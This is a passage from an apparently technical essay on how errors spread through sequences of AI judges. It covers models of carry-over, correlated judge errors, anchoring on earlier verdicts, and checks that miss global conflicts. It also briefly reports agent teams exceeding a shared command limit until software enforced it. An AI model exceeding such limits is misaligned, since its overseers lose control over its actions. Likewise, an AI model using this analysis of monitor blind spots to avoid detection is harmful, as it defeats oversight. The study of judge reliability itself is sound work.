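Mukherjee and colleagues also had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. These solutions were easier to judge than ones with natural errors. On the grade-school problems, GPT-4o with premises classified 86.7 percent of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65.2 percent in solutions with natural ones. An experiment that plants errors to study how they spread would probably overstate reviewers' accuracy.

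Datasets of faulty reasoning differ in how they treat the steps after a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels any stretch of reasoning that contains an error as wrong, however well it continues. The dataset in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) leaves out everything after the first mistake. In one of its examples, a model drops a pair of brackets from a logical expression and then evaluates the altered expression without making another mistake. The researchers considered the correctness of those later steps undefined.

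For reasoning about sound recordings, *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) judges the steps after an error by whether they rely on it. Suppose an early step reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording. A later step that only restates the reasoning so far counts as correct, but one that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as wrong. The paper also keeps the original diagnosis, a mistake about which sounds are present, so that the error isn't attributed to the logic.

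This rule suits a benchmark better than a review. The hospital's chart only repeats the averages, but it will mislead anyone who looks at it.

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake, but as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. How far an early error spreads depends largely on how often later steps correct it or start afresh.

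### A chain of verdicts

The simplest case is a chain in which each verdict rests on the one before. A verdict that accepts something false counts as wrong, even if the reviewer meant it conditionally. The *fresh error rate*, *e*, is the probability that a verdict is wrong when the one it rests on is right. The *carry-over rate*, *s*, is the probability that a verdict is wrong when the one it rests on is also wrong.

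Let *w*(*i*) be the probability that verdict *i* is wrong. The first verdict rests on nothing, so *w*(1) = *e*. After that, a verdict can be wrong because it carries over an error or because it makes a new one:

*w*(*i* + 1) = *s* *w*(*i*) + *e*(1 − *w*(*i*)).

If *s* = 1, an error never goes away. A verdict is then right only if every verdict up to and including it has avoided a fresh error, which gives

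*w*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

With a fresh error rate of 2 percent, the twentieth verdict is wrong 33 percent of the time. For other values of *s*, the solution is

*w*(*n*) = [*e*/(1 − *s* + *e*)] × [1 − (*s* − *e*)^*n*].

When *e* ≤ *s* < 1, the second bracket approaches 1 as the chain grows, and the error rate levels off at *e*/(1 − *s* + *e*), which is about 3.8 percent for *s* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.02. The table gives the probability of a wrong verdict at different points in the chain when *e* = 0.02.

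| Carry-over rate *s* | 5th verdict | 20th verdict | 100th verdict | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.9 | 7.9% | 15.4% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.99 | 9.4% | 30.4% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 33.2% | 86.7% | 100% |

Even partial correction eventually stops the growth. Each new verdict introduces an error with probability *e*(1 − *w*) and corrects an inherited one with probability (1 − *s*)*w*. When few verdicts are wrong, there is little to correct, so errors build up. As they do, corrections become more common, until the two rates match. A run of wrong verdicts lasts 1/(1 − *s*) verdicts on average, which is two when *s* = 0.5 and ten when *s* = 0.9, but the run never ends when *s* = 1.

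This works well only if correction is reasonably frequent. A reviewer who catches one inherited error in a hundred (*s* = 0.99) eventually stops the growth, but by then two verdicts in three are wrong. Over the first 20 verdicts, this reviewer does hardly better than one who catches none.

Later correction also doesn't make it more likely that every verdict is right. That requires avoiding a fresh error *n* times in a row, which has probability (1 − *e*)^*n* whatever the value of *s*. With 20 verdicts and *e* = 0.02, the probability is 67 percent. The carry-over rate does affect how many verdicts are wrong. On average, 3.7 of the 20 are wrong if *s* = 1 and 0.7 if *s* = 0.5. A hospital that cares only about the final recommendation should therefore focus on *s*, whereas someone who intends to reuse every part needs to lower *e*.

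Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, derive the same power for questions that take several steps to answer. One of their examples is a question about the birth date of the lead actor in a film directed by the person who wrote *Dune*. A model that names the wrong writer will look up the wrong film, so they count an answer as a success only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − *e* given that the earlier steps succeeded, then all *n* steps succeed with probability at least (1 − *e*)^*n*. This formula gives the 36 percent in the earlier example of 100 locked results, each wrong at most once in a hundred.

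Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, use the version with recovery. They trained a model to estimate two probabilities for each step of a solution, both of which can vary between steps. The "break" probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and corresponds to *e*. The "repair" probability is the chance that the step corrects an earlier error, and corresponds to 1 − *s*. Gan and colleagues argue against treating everything after the first error as invalid, because current models do go back and correct themselves. In a search for good solutions, their scoring model beat an established one by 5.6 percent on average. This is indirect evidence that recovery is worth modelling, though it concerns the reasoning itself and not verdicts about it.

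How a designer treats earlier verdicts strongly affects *s*. Under a lock, the later reviewer is not allowed to question the premise, so *s* should be close to 1 wherever a part relies on what the earlier verdict got wrong. It can be lower if the part hardly relies on the error, or if the conclusion is true for other reasons. For example, the hospital's new booking system might deserve to be extended because it is cheaper. A visible verdict lets the reviewer object, but judges tend to drift towards scores they have seen. With fresh verdicts, *s* should fall towards the ordinary error rate for material of that difficulty, provided the reviewer can see enough to notice the fault.

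### When one part supports several others

In a chain, each verdict directly supports only the next one. Real outputs branch, so a dozen later parts may depend on a single definition or data-cleaning script.

If *s* = 1, a wrong verdict spoils every verdict that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Suppose an output has 31 parts and the fresh error rate is 2 percent. If the parts form a chain, an average of 8.2 verdicts are wrong. If each part supports two others, in a tree with five levels, the average is 2.5. If one part supports the other 30 directly, the average is 1.2. Flatter structures have fewer wrong verdicts on average because most of their parts have no dependents. But in all three arrangements the other 30 parts depend on the first, so a wrong verdict on it spoils all the others.

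Partial correction helps less when the graph branches. Suppose *s* = 0.5 and the first verdict is wrong. Ignoring fresh errors, the chain will have about one further wrong verdict (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on), the tree will have four, and the flat structure will have 15. If every verdict has *b* direct dependents, the expected number of wrong verdicts is multiplied by *b* × *s* at each level, so it shrinks if that product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In a chain *b* = 1, so the number shrinks for any *s* below 1.

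Errors spread more when parts rest on several premises, because an error in any one of them can carry over. Suppose that a verdict is wrong at the carry-over rate *s* whenever at least one of its premises has a wrong verdict, and that the premises go wrong independently. With *s* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.02, the error rate levels off at 3.8 percent with one premise per verdict, 16.7 percent with two and about 39 percent with three. So a level of correction that keeps errors rare in a chain may be far too low for a mathematical proof in which every lemma cites three others.

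An error that nothing else relies on causes no further errors. Zhao and colleagues even told their AI annotators to mark a false remark as correct if no later step relies on it and it isn't part of the final answer. A reviewer of a hospital report could hardly mark false remarks as correct, but could reasonably spend less time on remarks that nothing else relies on than on the script that cleans the data.

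### False acceptance and false rejection

The chain model counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike, although they spread differently. In a locked review that stops at the first rejection, later checks can build only on acceptances, so only wrong acceptances can affect later verdicts. If one part in ten is faulty and the reviewer misses one fault in five, 2 percent of all parts are faulty but accepted.

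A false rejection stops the process, and whoever produced the part has a reason to complain. Balcan and colleagues make a similar argument for systems in which a verifier checks an AI model's reasoning as the model produces it. The model builds on any bad step the verifier accepts, but it can try again if the verifier rejects a good one. They prove that the rate of faulty reasoning in such a system depends on the verifier's false acceptances. They also show that strictness can lead to many more false rejections. For some kinds of verifier, tolerating one more false acceptance while the verifier learns can avoid arbitrarily many false rejections.

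Their argument relies on retries taking little time or computation. A false rejection is a nuisance if the part is a line of algebra, but a serious setback if redoing it takes a week of computation.

False rejections also spread when a program passes them down the graph. Mukherjee and colleagues ran their judges on solutions that had reached the right answer. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B classified 96.2 percent of the steps correctly with full context but only 77.9 percent with just the premises. For the 8B version, the figure fell from 90.6 to 51.0 percent. Narrower context made the judges more likely to reject steps, and the program probably lowered accuracy further, since it labels every passed step that depends on a falsely rejected one an accumulation error.

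A false rejection can also lead indirectly to a false acceptance. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a verifier wrongly rejects an early step, so the model takes a different route that contains a hidden fault. The verifier misses the fault because faults of that kind were very rare in its training data. They designed the case to prove a theorem about training methods, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the hospital's agent could similarly introduce a new fault by rewriting a good script to satisfy a reviewer.

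### When errors are not independent

In the chain model, *e* and *s* are constant and each verdict depends only on the one just before it. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rates can depend on the record of an agent's actions it reads, so a rate measured on one agent's work may not apply to another's. A designer who measured *e* on short, tidy outputs could be badly wrong about long ones. However, the paper is theoretical and leaves testing whether length matters to future work.

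Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the standard formula, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges had even more errors in common, including judges from different companies.

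The figure of 0.21 doesn't apply directly to a chain, because those judges all assessed the same items, while the verdicts in a chain concern different parts. Shared errors would probably affect a chain in two ways. Fresh errors would cluster, so fewer outputs would contain errors, but those that did would contain several. More importantly, *s* would rise, because allowing a later judge to disagree helps little if it has the same blind spot as the first. For example, a reviewer of B-C who also thinks that a blank appointment date means a corrupt row will not question why the thousand patients are missing.

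Wrong verdicts can also follow one another because the material is difficult. If a document is obscure, both the first and second reviewers are more likely to go wrong, even if neither sees the other's verdict. An estimate of *s* based on how often wrong verdicts follow wrong verdicts will therefore count some of these errors as propagation.

### Propagation in a working pipeline

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors spread through a pipeline of AI models. The pipeline turned human peer reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers into a benchmark for AI reviewers. Models split each review into single opinions, sorted the opinions into categories and grouped those that made the same point. When a reviewer had disagreed with a paper's authors or another reviewer, a model used the final summary of the reviews to decide who was right. Each stage took the previous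 stage's labels as given, so they were in effect fixed. PhD students then checked the results for 50 papers.

On one path, the pipeline sorted an opinion into a category and then settled any dispute between the reviewer and the authors. Deng and colleagues weighted each entry by the length of the review text.

| Category label | Share of review text | Dispute settled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.0% | 31.4% |
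| Wrong | 11.0% | 47.5% |

In the chain model's terms, *e* is about 0.31 and *s* is about 0.47. Mislabeled entries made up only 15.73 percent of the text in wrongly settled disputes. The overall error rate was 33.2 percent, so perfect labels would have reduced it by less than two percentage points.

On the other path, the pipeline also grouped the opinions before settling disputes between reviewers. The share there was 3.17 percent, but this figure is weak evidence because only two entries had an error in an earlier stage. Deng and colleagues considered that too few to report an error rate for them.

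Errors spread little on the first path because the early labels were mostly right and the chain had only two links. Wrong labels also did little harm, probably because the later stage hardly needed them. Whether a complaint about an experiment belongs under "method" or "comparisons" has little bearing on whether the authors answered it, and the model could still read the complaint, the reply and the summary. The hospital's reviewers depend much more heavily on earlier verdicts.

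Some of the difference between 31 and 47 percent may not come from propagation. Every dispute came out right for 48 percent of the papers, and every dispute came out wrong for 18 percent. Deng and colleagues conclude that some papers were hard to judge, which would raise the error rate at both stages. The human check also had a weakness. For rejected papers, the students agreed with the pipeline only half the time, and Deng and colleagues found cases in which a negative summary seemed to have swayed the students towards the reviewer even though the authors had a good answer.

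The share of 15.73 percent is also small because the later stage made so many mistakes of its own. Suppose it had settled only 2 percent of disputes wrongly when the label was right, but still 47.5 percent when the label was wrong. Entries with wrong labels would then have accounted for about 75 percent of the errors, although the labels and their effect on the later stage had not changed. As judges become more accurate on sound material, inherited errors will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors, unless the judges also become better at detecting them.

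### A limit of three judges in sequence

Some advice on how long a chain of judges should be rests on theory alone because measurements are lacking. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used AI models to judge medical AI. None had measured how errors build up from one judge to the next, so Li and colleagues calculated the probability that at least one of *k* judges makes a mistake as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the error rate of a single judge.

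Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital discharge summary that passes through three judges, one each for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. If each judge is wrong 15 percent of the time, at least one is wrong for 39 percent of summaries. With five judges, the figure is 56 percent. They recommend no more than three judges in sequence unless the designer can justify a longer chain with a worst-case analysis.

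The formula is the same as for a chain with *s* = 1, but here the 39 percent is the chance of at least one mistake. No error spreads in the example, because the judge of clarity doesn't rely on the judge of medication safety. The 39 percent would be the chance of a wrong final verdict only if each judge built on the last and never corrected anything.

Li and colleagues also present a version of the formula for judges whose errors correlate, and write that correlation increases the total error. But with their own numbers, the formula as printed gives about 19 percent, less than the 39 percent for independent judges. Correlation should lower this figure, because if all three judges always failed on the same summaries, at least one of them would fail on only 15 percent of summaries. It does, however, increase the chance that all three fail together and nobody notices.

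Nothing in the mathematics makes three a special number either. Li and colleagues propose a ceiling of 30 percent total error for low-risk uses and 5 percent for high-risk ones. Three judges who are each wrong 15 percent of the time exceed the first ceiling. Their total error would stay below 30 percent only if each were wrong less than about 11 percent of the time, and below 5 percent only if each were wrong less than about 1.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues call these ceilings preliminary and say they need testing on real clinical tasks.

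Limiting the length of a chain of verdicts makes most sense where later judges have to accept the verdicts they receive. If each judge instead catches half of the errors it inherits and makes new ones 15 percent of the time, the third verdict is wrong 22 percent of the time and the hundredth 23 percent.

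## What overlapping checks can and cannot catch

When checks overlap, two reviewers see the same material, but the overlap tests the first verdict only if the second reviewer judges that material again. When the first verdict is locked, part B of the hospital report is included in both checks but judged only in the first.

Suppose each judge has a 20 percent chance of missing a certain fault. Two independent judges have a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of both missing it. If the second judge simply keeps the first verdict, the miss rate stays at 20 percent. The rate falls in between if the second judge checks again but tends to overlook the same things. For example, if the second judge catches the fault in 30 percent of the cases where the first missed it, instead of the 80 percent expected from an independent judge, both miss it 14 percent of the time.

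| Checks covering the part | Independent verdicts | Each judge repeats 70% of misses | Inherited verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.8% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.8% | 20% |

The figure for five judges in the third column is probably too optimistic. A fault that four judges have missed is likely to be hard to catch, so the fifth will probably miss it more than 70 percent of the time.

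### How often two judges make the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for shared misses. If two judges miss a fault with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both miss rates are 0.2, the chance that both judges miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. If one judge repeats 70 percent of the other's misses, the correlation ρ is 0.625. Average correlations between AI judges tend to be lower. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 for a panel of nine. The table shows what such correlations would mean for two judges with these miss rates.

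| Source of the correlation | ρ | Both miss | Share of misses repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 7.4% | 37% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, models' own answers | 0.25 | 8.0% | 40% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 10.3% | 51% |

These are rough guides, because the correlations come from different tasks and some cover more than missed faults. They suggest that a fresh second verdict is usually well worth having, but much less valuable than an independent one.

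Averages hide the items that every judge gets wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. No amount of overlap among those nine judges would have caught these errors.

AI judges also tend to share their most confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors of a classifier called Jev from each of seven sets of graded work and checked how three language models had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87 and 48 percent. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since human raters had disagreed about most of Jev's. But where judges do share errors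 this often, judging an item again is hardly better than keeping the earlier verdict.

Asking the same question in two opposite ways can expose some shared errors, but not all. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If a judge accepts both, we know it is wrong about one of them, even without knowing the right answer. But a judge can flip the pair, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. If two judges flip the same pair, they agree with each other and neither contradicts itself.

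The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, using both the models' own yes-or-no answers and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. On three of the datasets, shared flips made up 23 to 73 percent of the cases where two probes accepted the same false claim. The models' own answers rarely produced shared flips, but mainly because the models said yes too readily and so contradicted themselves. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the answers. Asking both ways therefore helps, but it helps less as judges become more consistent.

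Choosing judges from different model families did little to reduce how often both accepted a false claim. With one kind of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both judges accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. This is because, in the formula, part of the overlap depends only on how often each judge is wrong, so a more accurate second judge may help more than a less similar one.

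Judges can also share a mistake because they all lack the same fact. In an experiment in *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), an AI model read a log of 60 edits to a shared setting and had to name the current version. It was right on all 40 logs when it could see the last edit. Without that edit, three answers were equally possible, and the model was right 12 to 17 times, about what guessing would achieve. A team of a planner and a verifier got 13 right, as did a majority vote over five answers. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

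In a follow-up with 80 new logs, Claude Haiku 5.5 usually named the version from before the hidden edit, so several copies of it would have agreed on the wrong answer. More reviewers would also agree on a wrong answer if they read only the hospital's headline and recommendation, because neither mentions the missing patients.

### When agreement on every overlap is enough

Reviewers of neighbouring parts can also each work out what their own part allows, then check that their findings match where the parts overlap. Whether this guarantees a consistent whole depends on how the checks overlap.

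We can treat each check as a list of the combinations of values it allows for the items it covers. Two checks agree if they allow the same combinations for the items they share. All the checks are consistent together if a single list of combinations for the whole output reproduces each check's list when limited to the items that check covers.

In *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) restate a 1983 database result by Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis. Agreement between every pair of checks guarantees that all the checks are consistent together, whatever the checks contain, exactly when the overlap structure is *acyclic*, meaning it has a join tree. A *join tree* connects the checks in a diagram without loops, where any item shared by two checks also appears in every check on the path between them.

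The hospital's four checks have one, since they form a line: A-B, B-C, C-D, D-E. Wider checks that each start one part further along also have one. This is enough because we can add the checks one at a time from one end. Anything a new check shares with the earlier checks is also in the one just before it, so if those two agree, any combination chosen so far can be extended to cover the new check.

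A loop breaks this argument. Suppose the hospital has a full patient list and a trimmed one. Let *x* be the list used in the analysis, *y* the list used in the figure and *z* the list used in a cost estimate. Three reviewers each compare two of them and report:

- *x* = *y*
- *y* = *z*
- *x* ≠ *z*

Each report leaves both lists possible for each item it covers, so the reports agree on every overlap. Any two can be true together, but all three cannot, because the first two imply that *x* = *z* and the third contradicts this. These checks have no join tree, because however they are arranged in a line, the two at the ends share an item that the middle one lacks.

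Heng notes that the reviewers miss the contradiction because they compare what they consider possible. If each had to name the actual list behind each item, at least one overlap would show a mismatch. A reviewer who records only "accept" gives the next reviewer even less information, because the verdict doesn't identify the list she had in mind.

A check that covers *x*, *y* and *z* together restores the guarantee, because all three narrow checks can attach to it directly. Such a check need not cover everything the others cover. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2025) gives an example with six items, A to F, and three checks in a ring: ABC, CDE and EFA. Adding a check of just A, C and E, the items where the others meet, makes the structure acyclic.

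Comparing checks three at a time would also catch the contradiction about patient lists, but it would miss one in a longer loop. For example, ten items in a ring could have nine reports that neighbouring items are equal and one that the remaining pair differs. Any nine of these reports can be true together, but all ten cannot. Heng proves that for any fixed group size, there is a contradiction that comparing groups of that size would miss.

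Loops of simple comparisons take little work to check in full. Heng gives the example of three agents who describe the same steel beam in different units. The first converts its length from 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres. The second converts this to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, and the third converts the inches back to metres. Each conversion looks plausible, but the final length is 1.016 metres. In a larger network, a checker can fix a value at one agent, carry it along a tree of links to all the others, and then test each link outside the tree. For a connected network, the number of tests is the number of links minus the number of agents, plus one.

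This shortcut works for reversible conversions and for reports that two things are the same or opposite. More complicated constraints can require a global search, which may take a lot of computation when many parts depend on one another.

### Conflicts that no pair of reviewers can see

Contradictions of this kind occur in real data. An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a subject, and matching programs link terms that mean the same thing in different ontologies. Heng examined their output on seven ontologies about academic conferences. Each link could look correct by itself, yet a chain of links through several ontologies could lead back to a different term in the first one. In one typical case, the chain made "Author" equivalent to "Author of paper", although they are distinct terms in the original ontology.

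Of 45 networks of links produced between 2018 and 2024, 23 contained at least one conflict that could not be found by comparing ontologies two at a time. A conflict signals a possible error but doesn't prove that a link is wrong, because an ontology may contain a needless distinction. But the links involved in these conflicts were more often missing from a reference list compiled by experts. In the 2025 data, the list lacked 42 percent of these links and 27 percent of the others.

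Heng then gave AI agents 40 sets of proposed links that contained such conflicts. A single agent that saw a whole set and knew the rules resolved every one. In another arm, each agent call saw only the links between two ontologies, and a program merged the results. Hidden conflicts remained in 9 of the 40 merged sets. Checking each pair separately flagged nothing, while checking the whole network found all nine. This is good evidence that splitting the work can leave conflicts behind, though it comes from one model and tasks chosen because they contained conflicts. The repair was less precise than the detection, as the agents deleted 47 links to resolve the nine conflicts.

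Overlapping checks can miss another kind of conflict even when the overlaps form a tree. If two agents share a budget of 10 and each plans to spend 6, each plan is within budget by itself. The plans have no items in common, so comparing them reveals no inconsistency, but together they cost 12. The theorem covers only the rules that some check contains, and neither agent's check contains the limit on their combined spending.

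Heng tested this with teams of agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. The teams exceeded the limit in all five trials. When they could see the current total, they still exceeded it in four of five. When the software refused the 21st command, they stayed within the limit every time. Five trials per condition is a small number, but the difference is large, and it shows that enforcing a shared limit works better than keeping agents informed of it. The hospital review has a similar gap, because no reviewer has the job of checking that the number of patients at the end matches the number at the start.

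### Which verdict takes the blame

Suppose reviewers take the three reports about patient lists one at a time and lock each verdict. For simplicity, assume they have no other evidence and accept a report unless it contradicts the verdicts already locked.

| Order of reports | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = *y*, *y* = *z*, *x* ≠ *z* | accept | accept | reject *x* ≠ *z* |
| *y* = *z*, *x* ≠ *z*, *x* = *y* | accept | accept | reject *x* = *y* |
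| *x* ≠ *z*, *x* = *y*, *y* = *z* | accept | accept | reject *y* = *z* |

The reviewers always blame the inconsistency on the last report they check. Suppose the false report is *x* = *y*, because the analysis and the figure use different lists. In the first order, the reviewers accept this report and then reject the true one, *x* ≠ *z*, so two of the three verdicts are wrong. They get all three right only if they happen to check the false report last. With three reports and one fault that is equally likely to be in any of them, this happens a third of the time. In a ring of ten reports, it happens a tenth of the time.

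More evidence doesn't help the last reviewer if she can't change earlier verdicts. Even if she sees that the cost estimate and the analysis use different lists, she must still either reject a report she knows to be true or accept three reports that contradict one another. The contradiction establishes only that at least one of the three is wrong.

N'guessan and Kim (2026), in *SEAM*, make a similar point about scientific models. When models of neighbouring zones in an industrial plant disagree where the zones meet, the disagreement alone doesn't identify the cause. The sensors in one zone may have drifted, its model may leave out a source of heat, or both models may be sound but nobody calibrated them at the boundary. N'guessan and Kim propose testing each explanation by changing only the part that would be at fault and checking whether that can remove the disagreement. If every earlier verdict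 is locked, only the newest can change, which amounts to assuming in advance that the newest is at fault.

### Consistent, true and sufficient

A set of verdicts can be fully consistent and still be false, so agreement is strong evidence only if the verdicts had a real chance to disagree. The hospital's analysis, figure, claim and recommendation all agree because they all rest on the same 9,000 patients. N'guessan and Kim illustrate this with two sets of models. Three accurate models that were trained separately disagree where their regions overlap, while three rougher ones agree exactly because they all derive from the same underlying description. Anyone who judged the two sets only by their overlaps would prefer the less accurate one.

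An output can also fail when every step is true. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers require several facts. They call a response *locally sound* if the evidence and earlier steps support every step, and *globally sufficient* if the reasoning addresses the question and establishes the submitted answer.

In one example, a model was asked whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. It correctly stated that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first. It then answered *Please Give*. A reviewer who checked only the five steps of reasoning would find nothing wrong.

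Human annotators examined 2,598 responses from three open-weight models and found 145 that were sound at every step but insufficient as a whole. These made up 5.6 percent of all responses, but nearly half of the 313 insufficient ones.

| What went wrong in the 145 responses | Number |
|---|---|
| The reasoning established the right answer, but the model submitted another | 69 |
| The reasoning pursued something other than what the question asked | 51 |
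| The reasoning stopped before it established the right answer | 25 |

The rate may differ for longer outputs or stronger models. The study also leaves out failures caused by missing evidence, because the evidence always contained what the model needed to answer the question.

Tools that compare claims with the evidence mostly missed these failures. When Chu and colleagues set each tool to flag at most 5 percent of the reliable responses, the best one caught 11 percent of the 145, but 41 percent of the responses with an unsound step. Judges with a more specific question did better. One checked whether the reasoning pursued what the question asked, and it caught 67 percent of the responses that pursued something else. Another checked whether the reasoning established the submitted answer, and it caught 57 percent of the cases where the model submitted a different answer from the one it had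 established.

Neither of these judges saw the evidence, so adding a similar check to a review in parts could take little work. One more reviewer would read the original request, the accepted conclusions and the final answer, and judge only whether they connect. She would not replace the other reviewers. The annotators also found 371 responses that were sufficient but contained an unsound step, and 199 sufficient responses had the wrong answer. The hospital report would pass her check even though its claim is false, because it answers the hospital's question and its recommendation follows from the claim.

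## How seeing an earlier verdict changes a judge's own

When an earlier verdict is locked, a later judge is not allowed to disagree with it. If she can see the verdict and is free to disagree, she may still do so less often than if she hadn't seen it. The effect of a lock follows from the rules of the review, but only an experiment can measure the effect of seeing a verdict, by giving judges the same material with and without it.

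The pull affects how much a second opinion is worth. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, calls a doctor's answer an "endorsement" if it was given with the machine's verdict on screen, which means only that the doctor checked and did not object. It calls an answer given without the verdict a "measurement". If the hospital's second reviewer passes part B while looking at the first reviewer's acceptance, the hospital has one measurement and one endorsement.

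### An earlier score in the prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight language models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts covered summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and all were competent but not excellent. Each model scored each text under three conditions:

- The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- The revision prompt added that the text was a revision.
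- The anchored prompt also gave an attempt number and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it contained no information about the text, but the judge had no way to detect this. They repeated every combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings and got 185,271 valid evaluations. The table compares the anchored prompt with the plain one.

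| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in scores was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Neither of the two rises in acceptance was significant. A small change in a score near the pass mark can change the verdict, which is why Gemma lost more acceptances than DeepSeek although Gemma's scores barely moved.

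The design doesn't isolate the effect of the prior score, because the anchored prompt also added the attempt number and laid out the information differently. A fair test of the score alone would compare it with an irrelevant number in the same place. Some of the effect may come from learning that the text had failed before, whatever the score was. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 was 93 percent likely to give a 5 with the plain prompt and almost certain to give a 4 with the anchored one, and it hardly mattered whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, though, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score.

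Every prior score was also a fail, so the experiment can't show how much an earlier pass raises a judge's chance of accepting. That effect matters more when the errors that spread are false acceptances.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1 with that summary. Without a remedy, the anchored prompt lowered the score by 0.43. Asking the judge to reason through each criterion separately increased the drop to 0.63. With a warning to disregard earlier scores, the drop was 0.46. The warning stopped the judge from following the size of the prior score, but the judge still marked the text down.

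### Earlier labels on real messages

The same researchers then used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older AI classifier had got about half of them right.

GPT-4.1 re-judged the 222 items the classifier had labeled incorrectly. It corrected 48 when it did not see the old label but only 25 when it did, a 48 percent drop. Describing the task as a revision without showing the label did not reduce the number of corrections. Even without the label, GPT-4.1 failed to correct 174 errors, so most of the errors that remained when it saw the label would have remained after a fresh review too.

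The researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these messages right when it saw no label. When it saw the wrong label, it switched to that label for 17 of the 167, or 10.18 percent.

The warning worked better here than it had on scores. With the warning, the judge was as accurate when it saw the wrong label as when it didn't, and only 7 of 163 correct judgements switched. The warning also cut the share of blocked corrections among the classifier's errors from 48 to 24 percent. Step-by-step reasoning helped less clearly, and 20 of 149 correct judgements still switched. Each remedy was tested on only one model and two kinds of task, so a designer would have to test a warning on the actual review before relying on it. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is a more direct solution.

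In the chain model, blocked corrections raise the carry-over rate *s*. Suppose a fresh judge would correct 80 percent of the errors it inherits, so *s* = 0.20. If seeing an earlier verdict blocks 48 percent of those corrections, the judge corrects only about 42 percent of the errors it inherits, and *s* rises to 0.58. With a fresh error rate *e* of 2 percent, the long-run share of wrong verdicts rises from about 2.4 to 4.6 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because GPT-4.1 was judging the same message again, not a new part that depended on it.

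The illustration also omits the possibility that a correct earlier verdict prevents a fresh error, which would lower *e*. In the long run, the ratio of wrong to right verdicts is *e*/(1 − *s*), so showing earlier verdicts lowers that ratio if the share of fresh errors it prevents is larger than the share of corrections it blocks. In this example, *e* would have to fall from 2 percent to just over 1 percent to offset the blocked corrections. Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed a judge a correct label, so we can't tell from their data whether such a fall is realistic.

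### A run of verdicts on other items

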